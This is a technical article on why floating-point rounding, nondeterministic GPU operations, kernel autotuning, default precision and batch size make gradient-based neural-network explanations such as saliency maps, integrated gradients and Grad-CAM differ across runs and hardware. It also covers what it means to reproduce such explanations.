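# Floating-point differences and the reproducibility of gradient-based neural-network explanations

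## Gradient-based explanations, rounding, and what counts as reproducing a result

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network's output is a set of importance scores, one for each part of the input, computed by differentiating the output with respect to the input. The parts are pixels for an image classifier and words or pieces of words for a text model. Developers can use the scores to check, for instance, whether a classifier depends on the background of a photograph and hardly at all on the object in it. Together the scores form an *attribution map*, also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap.

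Computers compute gradients with limited precision, and they do not all round in the same places. Rerunning an explanation on another machine, with the same model and image, may therefore give different numbers. Whether the rerun has reproduced the explanation depends on the definition of "reproduce", and there are at least four sensible ones.

### The forward and backward pass

A network is a chain of layers, each turning one array of numbers into another. In the *forward pass* the program sends the input $x$ through the layers in order, and each layer's output numbers are its *activations*. A classifier's last layer produces one number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, called the class score or *logit*. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

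The *gradient* of $S_c$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Each is the rate at which the score changes when input $i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The *backward pass* computes this list by the chain rule, starting at the score and multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn until it reaches the input.

Those derivatives depend on the activations. Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(z, 0)$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) writes its backward rule as a factor of 1 where $z$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring activations, passes the derivative back only to that activation. Rounding errors from the forward pass therefore carry over into the backward pass, which adds more.

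### Five explanation methods

Plain saliency is the absolute value of the gradient:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map ranks inputs by how strongly a small change in each would move the model's score. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest gradient magnitude across each pixel's colour channels.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value itself:

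$$M_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a second input $x'$ for comparison, the *baseline*, for example a black image:

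$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps.

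SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Grad-CAM works on a convolutional layer inside the network, usually the last one, whose activations form a stack of small images $A^k$ called feature maps. With $Z$ the number of positions in each feature map,

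$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the VGG image network.

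A one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how some of these methods differ. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so plain saliency and gradient times input both give 0, even though the output is higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, integrated gradients scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

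With a finite number of steps, the equality is only approximate. In the example, if the derivative at the kink is taken as 0, four steps give 0.5 and fifty give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check the total and increase $m$ if it is off. Two people who choose different $m$ will disagree even in exact arithmetic, because this error does not come from rounding.

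The same goes for several other choices that a method's name leaves open. Sundararajan and colleagues state their definition for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while Grad-CAM and plain saliency start from the score before softmax. SmoothGrad depends on $\sigma$, $n$ and the random draws. Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. SmoothGrad also has two versions. The original formula averages signed gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, average the absolute values of the gradients. They point out that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model. Measuring the effect of rounding requires holding all of these choices fixed, including the random draws.

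### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $f$, and stands for $\pm 1.f \times 2^e$. The exponent bits set the range, and the fraction bits set how closely the representable numbers lie together. When the exact result of an operation falls between two of them, the processor rounds, normally to the nearer one. The *unit roundoff* $u$ is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause. With $t$ fraction bits it equals $2^{-(t+1)}$, and for an addition

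$$\mathrm{fl}(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + \delta),\qquad |\delta| \le u$$

where $\mathrm{fl}$ denotes the rounded result.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest to largest normal magnitude | Unit roundoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
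| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 65,504 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

"Normal" magnitudes are those that the format holds at full precision; below the smallest one, the relative rounding error can exceed $u$. BF16 has FP32's range in only 16 bits, which leaves little precision, so 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1. TF32 is the only one that is a mode of arithmetic rather than a storage format. The matrix units of recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) can take FP32 numbers, round them to ten fraction bits, multiply them, and add the products in FP32. A program can therefore keep every array in FP32 and still multiply with only the precision of FP16.

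Because every addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. In FP32 the representable numbers around 100,000,000 lie 8 apart. So 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and

$$(100000000 + 1) - 100000000 = 0,\qquad (100000000 - 100000000) + 1 = 1$$

Both are 1 in exact arithmetic, but floating-point addition is not *associative*. The example is extreme because the large terms cancel, so the exact sum is only the part lost to rounding. But matrix products and convolutions consist of long sums with terms of both signs, and different processors and libraries add those terms in different orders.

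Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured how much reordering changes a plain sum. They drew lists of FP64 numbers from a normal distribution, summed each list, shuffled it and summed it again. They report a difference of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for lists of a hundred numbers. For a million numbers it reached 4.3 × 10⁻¹³, a relative difference of 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 28 unit roundoffs. The same multiple in FP32 would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The experiment involved no network or explanation, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the differences are where they first arise.

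Rounding also limits a guarantee that the theory of explanations relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive identical attributions, a condition they call *implementation invariance*. They note that gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one breaks the function into steps. This holds for real numbers, but in floating point, two programs that add the same terms in different orders compute slightly different functions, and their gradients are not guaranteed to agree.

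How far apart the gradients can drift depends on how smooth the network is. Smilkov and colleagues added one sample of noise with standard deviation 0.01 to an image and followed the derivative for a single pixel along the line between the two versions. A person could not tell the images apart, and the classifier labelled every image on the line correctly, but the derivative fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. A stable prediction therefore does not guarantee a stable gradient. The experiment changed the input, however, and does not show that rounding alone produces swings of this size. If the pixel values were of order one, which the paper does not specify, the noise was more than 100,000 times as large as one FP32 rounding.

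### Four meanings of "reproduced"

The narrowest meaning of reproducibility is *run-to-run determinism*, which means that the same program, on the same machine with the same software, returns the same bits every time. Most machine-learning frameworks have a setting intended to provide it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) stress in *OPEN-1B* that this does not guarantee the same bits on other hardware. Two different GPU models can each repeat a computation exactly and still produce results that differ from each other.

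*Cross-platform bitwise reproducibility* requires identical bits on different hardware, so even a difference in the last digit counts as a failure. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote a library that fixes the order of every sum on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple GPUs, which slows computation somewhat. They used it to train a language model whose individual training steps, by their account, an outsider can replay bit for bit on other machines. Each training step includes a backward pass, so gradients can in principle meet this requirement. But those gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and nobody in that project computed attribution maps.

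Most people who compare explanations across machines will want something weaker, *agreement within a tolerance*. One way of writing it, for maps $a$ and $b$ and a tolerance $\tau$, is

$$\max_i |a_i - b_i| \le \tau \max_i |a_i|$$

Results can agree closely without being bitwise identical. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph network (a network for data made of linked items) to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects. They kept training deterministic but let one operation in the forward pass add its terms in varying order. On average, 12% of the output numbers differed between runs, but the mean relative difference was only 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The runs therefore fail the bitwise standard but would meet almost any tolerance someone would choose for predictions. The measurement covers only predictions, and maps may need a different tolerance.

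A tolerance can also be too strict. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that some correctness tests for CP2K, a quantum-mechanical simulation program, allow a deviation of only 10⁻¹⁴. Reordering the sum of a million numbers above changed the result by over forty times that much, even though the program had no mistakes.

In the loosest sense, which is often the one that matters, a result is reproduced if the new map leads to the same conclusion. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels, and the ranking stays the same if every score grows by 10%, even though the new map would fail a 1% tolerance. They then located objects by using the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency as a sample of the object and those below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of a Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected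 region.

Two machines can agree closely on every value and still reach different conclusions if those depend on a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15% of the maximum, and two bright regions touch only through one cell, whose value is 15.0001% of the maximum on one machine and 14.9999% on the other. The first machine joins the regions and draws a box around both, while the second draws a box around only one. This example is constructed, and nobody seems to have counted how often such cases occur, but they are possible under any rule with a threshold.

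Conclusions drawn by eye also depend on how the map is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and that a map may look almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for which they suggest the 99th percentile. Without the cap, the brightness of every pixel depends on a single extreme value, so two maps that agree nearly everywhere can look different if that value shifts.

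### Fixed weights and retrained models

All four meanings assume that both parties explain the same model. In the *fixed-weights* case, both parties do so because one publishes the trained weights and the other loads them. Any difference between the two maps then comes from the arithmetic or from the settings of the explanation method. This is the case where it makes sense to speak of a *noise floor*, the difference between maps that arithmetic alone produces when the model, input and method stay the same.

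In the *retraining* case, the second person has the data and the training program and trains the network again. Donaghy and colleagues note that even repeating the training procedure exactly produces slightly different weights, for the same reason that sums differ. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained their graph network 1,000 times with one order-dependent operation left in, and got 1,000 different sets of weights with similar losses. The two maps then come from different functions, so both can be correct even though they differ, and a more precise backward pass will not remove the difference.

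## Why the same model gives different numbers on different machines

When the weights are fixed, some causes of rounding differences act between repeated runs on a single machine. Others appear only when the *platform* changes, meaning the processor together with its libraries, compiler and default settings, so repeating a computation on one machine does not reveal them. Researchers have measured the effects of these causes mostly on predictions and single operations, and hardly at all on attribution maps.

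| Cause | Between repeated runs on one machine | Between platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic additions | Yes | Yes |
| Different splits of a sum | Only if atomic additions combine the parts | Yes |
| Kernel selection by timing | Yes, after a restart or recompilation | Yes |
| Fast convolution algorithms | Only through selection by timing | Yes |
| Accumulation inside matrix units | No | Yes |
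| TF32 or BF16 as the default for FP32 data | No | Yes |
| Batch size | Only if the batch size changes | Only if the batch size differs |
| Exponential and similar functions | Not as a rule | Yes |

### Atomic additions and split sums

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and several of them often add numbers to the same memory location. An *atomic addition* ensures that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on which thread gets there first. If the location starts at zero and receives only two contributions, the order doesn't matter, because $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same number. With three or more, the order can change the last bits of the sum, so the result can differ from one run to the next. Libraries often permit this by default. Intel's oneDNN, for instance, leaves deterministic execution off unless the user asks for it.

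Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations that the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, list as non-deterministic, with 10,000 runs on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and found that only nine gave results that varied between runs. The largest mean relative differences were 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ for `index_add`, which adds rows of one array to chosen rows of another, and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the two-dimensional transposed convolution. The convolution result is relevant to gradient-based explanations because a transposed convolution is the same calculation as the input gradient of an ordinary convolution, but the operation was tested on its own, outside a network.

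Whether such noise is Gaussian can depend on how the numbers are added. Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeatedly summed a million FP64 numbers on an Nvidia V100. The errors approached a Gaussian distribution when the threads first added up blocks in a fixed order and used atomic additions only for the block totals, but not when the threads added every number atomically. A standard deviation from a few repeated runs may therefore be a poor guide to the worst case.

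Sums can also come out differently without a race between threads. A program that splits a sum over several cores adds up each part and then combines the parts, and the split determines which roundings occur. For example, one core that starts with 100,000,000 and adds fifteen ones in FP32, one at a time, gets 100,000,000, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If two cores take eight terms each, they get 100,000,000 and 8, which add up to 100,000,008. The exact sum is 100,000,015.

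GPU libraries split each sum in a matrix product into parts when the output is too small to occupy all the cores. This technique is called *split-K*, where K is the length of the sum. If the library combines the parts in a fixed order, the same GPU returns the same bits every time, but a GPU with a different number of cores may split the sum differently.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) also split sums, because their SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions work on several numbers at once. A 256-bit register holds eight FP32 numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so one CPU may build up eight partial sums in parallel where a newer one builds up sixteen. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 of them CPUs, with the same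 software and inputs. Depending on the model, the CPUs produced between 3 and 16 different vectors of class probabilities, but repeated runs on the same CPU always gave identical results.

On machines with two cores, the CPUs fell into five groups, with identical outputs within each group, and the groups matched the SIMD instructions each CPU supports. With sixteen cores, only three groups remained. Schlögl and colleagues explain that each core's share of the work had become too small for the wide instructions, so CPUs that differ in their widest instructions did the same arithmetic. The number of cores a cloud provider assigns can therefore change the result even on the same CPU model.

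### Kernel selection and fast convolutions

Libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, and the choice among them often follows a fixed rule based on the GPU and the shape of the arrays. The choice is then stable on one machine but can differ between machines. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, computed seven matrix products in FP32 with Nvidia's cuBLAS library on three GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. None of the seven had identical bits on all three. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, and the largest difference in each case was between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale. Some pairs of GPUs gave identical results for some products, which Cooper and colleagues attribute to the same kernel being chosen on both.

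Instead of following a rule, a program can time several kernels and keep the fastest, which is called *autotuning*. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes such an option for cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. For each new convolution size, cuDNN can time several algorithms, and PyTorch then uses the fastest until the process ends. Timing noise can lead to a different choice in the next process, so ten repetitions inside one process will miss this cause. The test needs to restart the process between repetitions.

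Near-ties between kernels are common enough to affect which one is chosen. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search for nine matrix shapes on three GPUs. The search chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three shapes, and repeating it on a single GPU changed the result for one shape. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same classifier on the same input in 33 fresh sessions on one Nvidia P100 and saw six different sequences of convolution algorithms, which led to four different outputs. Across all their GPU tests, 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable. The host computer also affected which algorithms were chosen on the same GPU model.

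For convolutions the choice of algorithm changes more than the order of a sum. The direct method multiplies each filter weight by the input value under it and adds the products. Other methods reach the same result by way of a Fourier transform or, with the Winograd method, through a rearrangement that saves multiplications. For inputs $d_0,\dots,d_3$ and a filter $g_0, g_1, g_2$, the first of two neighbouring outputs is

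$$y_0 = d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2$$

and the Winograd method computes it as

$$y_0 = (d_0 - d_2)\,g_0 + (d_1 + d_2)\,\frac{g_0 + g_1 + g_2}{2} + (d_2 - d_1)\,\frac{g_0 - g_1 + g_2}{2}$$

The second output reuses the last two products, so the two outputs together need four multiplications instead of the direct method's six. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the formulas are equal. This equality depends on terms such as $d_2g_0$ appearing with opposite signs and cancelling, but in floating point they cancel incompletely.

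Schlögl and colleagues traced one difference in outputs between two Nvidia cards, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, to the choice of convolution algorithm. The cards used the same algorithm for the network's first fifteen convolutions. For the sixteenth, they used different variants of matrix multiplication, but the results were identical bit for bit. For the last three, one card switched to the Winograd algorithm while the other continued to use matrix multiplication, and the outputs differed from that point on.

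### Matrix units and default precision

Two GPUs can give different results even if they run the same kernel with the same reduction order. The matrix units of Nvidia GPUs, called tensor cores, add several products in one step and do not round each addition as the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic prescribes. Nvidia does not document the details, but researchers have inferred from tests, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, that the units cut off low-order bits where the standard calls for rounding to the nearest number, and that the width of the intermediate results changes from one GPU generation to the next.

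The ordinary multiply-add instruction on the same GPUs does follow the standard, so it returns the same bits on every generation. To test their diagnosis, Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that use only this instruction and whose reduction order depends only on the shape of the matrices. All seven of their products then matched bit for bit on the three GPUs. This covers the linear layers of a forward pass, but they did not test gradients.

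Default precision can produce much larger differences. Pazienza (2026) reports in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* that when a program does not specify the precision of an FP32 matrix product, Google's JAX framework uses BF16 on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), TF32 on GPUs, and true FP32 on CPUs. The same program therefore runs at a different precision on each type of hardware, without warning the user. The unit roundoff of TF32 is about 8,000 times that of FP32, and that of BF16 is about 65,000 times that of FP32.

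Turning off TF32 in PyTorch may not turn it off everywhere. Cooper and colleagues point out that Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, also multiplies FP32 data in TF32 by default on recent Nvidia GPUs, and that PyTorch's TF32 setting does not affect Triton kernels.

### Batch size and mathematical functions

Programs usually send several inputs through a network together, as a *batch*. In exact arithmetic, each input's result would not depend on the other inputs. On a computer, the batch size changes the shape of the matrices, which can change the kernel, the matrix instruction or the way the library splits a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates this with one matrix product. Multiplying the first row alone gives values that differ by up to 1,669 from the first row of the full 2,048-row product. The example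 exaggerates the effect because each output is the sum of 4,096 positive and negative products, some as large as a million in magnitude, that largely cancel. Each version returns the same bits on every run, so the difference cannot come from threads finishing in a different order.

Batch size is easy to overlook in explanation software. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need many gradients for one map, and a program can compute them all at once or in smaller batches. Two people who use the same number of steps may use different batch sizes because one GPU has less memory.

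The last cause is that libraries use different approximations for functions such as the exponential, which softmax and several activation functions need. IEEE 754 fixes the results of addition, multiplication, division and square root to the last bit, but only recommends correct rounding for the exponential. Thinking Machines mentions in passing that some CPU kernels use one version of a function for most of an array and another for the rest, and that the two do not always agree to the last bit. There is little other evidence, and neither Schlögl and colleagues nor Pazienza measured this cause separately.

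### What the backward pass adds

In a forward pass, a program can usually assign each output number to one thread, which adds up the terms in a fixed order. In the backward pass, an input that fed many outputs receives a gradient contribution from each of them. If the program still divides the work by output, many threads have to add to the same memory location, which is easiest to do with atomic additions.

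Convolutions are the clearest case. Under a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the border feeds nine positions in every output feature map, and its gradient is a sum over all of them. NVIDIA's 2019 talk *Determinism in Deep Learning* traced unrepeatable results from convolutions in TensorFlow to atomic additions and autotuning. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends* lists the routines in cuDNN 9.9 that can return different bits on the same GPU because of atomic additions, and the list for version 9.10.2 is the same. It includes the backward pass of max-pooling and one algorithm for the input gradient of a convolution, but no forward convolution. It also includes two algorithms for the gradient with respect to the filters, but an attribution map does not need that gradient.

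The list was no longer on that page by October 2026, so it is a guide to those versions and doesn't guarantee how current ones behave. NVIDIA did not promise bit-identical results across GPU architectures for any cuDNN routine.

In max-pooling, the order of addition can matter only when the windows overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one activation can be the largest in up to four windows and so receive up to four gradient contributions. If the windows do not overlap, it receives at most one, so there is nothing to reorder.

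Index operations behave similarly. Looking up rows in a table is a plain copy in the forward pass, but if the program looks up one row several times, the backward pass has to add that row's gradients together. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* gives an example where the lookup function `index_select` runs normally but its backward pass on a GPU raises an error, because it calls the non-deterministic `index_add`. In the PyTorch forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, which is about looking up word vectors, someone replied that PyTorch guarantees a deterministic backward pass only when the user switches on deterministic algorithms.

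This case is harmless for many text explanations, because they often use the gradient with respect to the word vectors, which come after the lookup, so the backward pass need not continue into the table. But in a graph network the lookups may gather the input features, and then the gradient of those features does pass through `index_add`. Padding can also cause differences. Another thread, *Clarity on nondeterminism with torch.nn.functional.pad*, quotes a PyTorch note that the backward pass of padding may vary on Nvidia GPUs, which makes sense for kinds of padding that copy one border value to several places.

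Attention, the operation by which each position in a text or image draws on the others, is probably the most important case for current models. In the forward pass, each position (the *query*) sums over the positions it draws on (the *keys*), so one core can compute the whole sum for a query. The backward pass needs both a sum over keys for each query and a sum over queries for each key, and no single way of dividing the work keeps both kinds of sum inside one core.

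PyTorch has four implementations of attention and picks one at run time. According to PyTorch, all four have a deterministic forward pass, but three have a non-deterministic backward pass by default. FlashAttention uses atomic additions in its backward pass, the memory-efficient version may split the work over keys, and the cuDNN version has no deterministic backward pass that PyTorch can use. The fourth computes attention from ordinary matrix products and a softmax, and is repeatable with PyTorch's deterministic setting on. According to Thinking Machines, a common FlashAttention version written in Triton avoids atomic additions by recomputing some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

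All of this comes from documentation, which lists the gradients that can vary but not the size of the variation. The documentation can also be wrong. Shanmugavelu and colleagues expected from PyTorch's list that they could use a deterministic version of `scatter_reduce`, but they got an error when they requested it.

### How far the differences carry in predictions

Schlögl and colleagues recorded the output of all 60 layers of one image classifier on different CPUs. The first convolution already produced several distinct results. ReLU layers reduced the differences and other layers increased them again, but the predicted label rarely changed.

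They also converted the model to other formats. The CPUs formed nine groups in FP32, four in FP64 and three in FP16, with identical outputs within each group. FP16 numbers lie so far apart that small disagreements often round to the same value, so the low count does not mean that FP16 is the most accurate of the three. It was also hard to predict which CPUs would share a group in FP16. AMD processors of a single generation fell into all three groups, depending on the number of cores.

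Small numerical differences can have large effects when a model chooses between nearly equal options. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models in twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in exact arithmetic the twelve answers to a question would be identical. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

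That test has only 30 problems, so each one changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. On the larger test MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Individual answers were much less stable than the accuracy: more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two candidates for the next token had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Rounding can reverse such an order, and the model then predicts every later token from different text.

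An attribution map for a fixed text involves no such chain of choices, so the 9 points do not apply to it. They would matter to someone who explains the answer each machine generates, because the two maps would explain different texts. The input is also worth checking, because Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt contains the current date. When their tests ran over midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs for that reason alone.

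Pazienza's study of AlphaFold 3 separates the causes more carefully than the others. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. For each input and random seed, it produces five candidate structures and ranks them. Pazienza ran it with the same weights, inputs and seeds on two TPU generations, three Nvidia GPUs and an Intel CPU, and registered the plan for the core comparison before the main runs. To isolate the effect of recompiling the program, he also ran the main settings a second time on each accelerator in a fresh process.

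Recompiling left all 1,500 structures from each TPU identical. On the L4, a smaller Nvidia GPU, it changed the top-ranked candidate in 7.3% of 300 predictions. Switching between the two TPU generations changed the top candidate in 18.0%, and switching between the newer TPU and the L4 changed it in 20.7%. No structure was identical between any two platforms, but the differences were small. Between the TPUs, the small molecule bound to the protein shifted by a median of 0.0165 ångström, compared with 0.186 ångström for a new random seed. Shifts of this size could still swap the best two candidates because their scores were typically so close.

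In follow-up experiments, either turning off autotuning or turning on the setting for deterministic operations was enough to remove the differences between compilations on the L4. But with deterministic operations on, the L4 still differed from the newer TPU in 21.0% of predictions, no better than before. Requesting full precision for FP32 matrix products did not make the two platforms agree, because the main part of the network runs in BF16 regardless of that setting. Converting that part to FP32 without requesting full-precision products did not help either. Making both changes reduced the rate of differing predictions to 0.3%. These experiments compared predictions from a single program and did not compute gradients, but they show that a cause can matter even when fixing it alone brings no improvement.

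### Concurrency or batch size

People who send the same prompt to a language model several times often get different answers, even when the model always takes the most probable token. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of concurrent threads. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and rejects it, because a matrix product repeated 1,000 times on a GPU returned the same bits every time, and a language model's forward pass typically contains no atomic additions. It attributes the different answers to changes in the number of other users' requests that the server handles in the same batch.

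Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that give the same result at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence for that server and model, since removing the proposed cause removed the variation. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues do not contradict it, because they compared different set-ups and did not test whether one unchanged set-up varies from run to run.

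Autotuning, as well as batch size, can change the results of a forward pass. It accounts for the varying results from the P100 in the study by Schlögl and colleagues and the L4 in Pazienza's study, where no other users were involved.

Concurrency matters more for attribution maps than for the forward pass alone, because the backward pass uses atomic additions, which the forward pass lacks. Thinking Machines names the backward pass of FlashAttention as an exception to its own argument. Batch size matters less, because someone who computes maps on their own machine sets it themselves, and other users' requests can't change it. Nobody seems to have repeated the thousand-run test with attribution maps, but the pattern of disagreement still gives a good first indication of the cause. If maps differ within one process at the same batch size, atomic additions are the most likely reason. If they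 differ only after a restart, autotuning is more likely. If they change only when the batch size does, the library is probably using another kernel or splitting its sums differently.

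## How a small error in the activations becomes an error in the gradient

Most of these causes change only the last digits of a network's activations. A linear layer's derivatives do not depend on those digits, but at a ReLU or max-pooling layer a difference in the eighth digit can add or remove a whole contribution to the gradient. The derivation below uses ordinary calculus. Most of the relevant experiments measured gradients with respect to a network's weights. Only one group measured attribution maps, and it changed the input rather than the arithmetic.

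### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

Let $a_0 = x$ be the input and $a_l = f_l(a_{l-1})$ the activations after layer $l$, up to the last layer $L$. The *Jacobian* $J_l$ of a layer is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla S_c(x) = J_1(a_0)^T\, J_2(a_1)^T \cdots J_L(a_{L-1})^T\, e_c$$

where $T$ swaps rows and columns and $e_c$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at position $c$. The backward pass works through this product from the right, with $g_L = e_c$ and $g_{l-1} = J_l(a_{l-1})^T g_l$, so each $g_l$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations $a_l$.

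If an activation stored in the forward pass is slightly wrong, the program evaluates the next layer's Jacobian at a slightly wrong point. How much this matters depends on the layer:

| Layer | Derivative | Change if the activations are off by $\delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear or convolutional, $Wa + b$ | $W$ | None |
| Smooth activation function, $\varphi(z)$ | $\varphi'(z)$ | About $\varphi''(z)\,\delta$ |
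| Product of two activations, $uv$ | $v$ for $u$, and $u$ for $v$ | The error in the other factor |
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | None, unless $z$ changes sign |
| Max-pooling | 1 for the largest entry, 0 for the rest | None, unless another entry becomes the largest |

Attention contains products of activations, because it multiplies queries by keys and the resulting weights by values.

### Errors from the forward pass and from the backward pass

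Write $\hat a_l = a_l + \delta_l$ for the activations that a machine actually stores, and $\rho_l$ for the rounding error it makes while multiplying by layer $l$'s Jacobian. The backward pass on that machine is

$$\hat g_{l-1} = J_l(\hat a_{l-1})^T\, \hat g_l + \rho_l$$

To first order, the error $\delta_{l-1}$ changes the Jacobian by some table $D_l$, whose entries come from the last column above. Leaving out products of two errors, the total error in the input gradient is

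$$\hat g_0 - g_0 \;\approx\; \sum_{l=1}^{L} J_1^T \cdots J_{l-1}^T\,\big(D_l^T g_l + \rho_l\big)$$

The terms with $D_l$ come from the forward pass and those with $\rho_l$ from the backward pass. Both then pass through the Jacobians of all the earlier layers, which can enlarge or shrink them.

Running the backward pass in high precision on activations from a low-precision forward pass separates the two sources of error, because it leaves almost only the $D_l$ terms. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, did this for training gradients of the language model Gemma-4. The resulting gradient was nearly the same as with a low-precision backward pass, so the error in that case came from the activations.

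In a network made only of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, every $D_l$ is zero if no unit switches, so the forward errors do not affect the gradient of a score before softmax. Two machines then multiply the same matrices, and their plain saliency maps differ only by the rounding in the backward pass. Forward errors can still affect the gradient of a probability, because the derivative of softmax depends on the scores.

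The backward rounding $\rho_l$ is usually small. Each entry of $J_l^T g_l$ is a sum of products, and adding $n$ terms $t_i$ causes an error of at most about $(n-1)\,u \sum |t_i|$. This error is small compared with the terms, but may not be small compared with their sum, because the terms can cancel.

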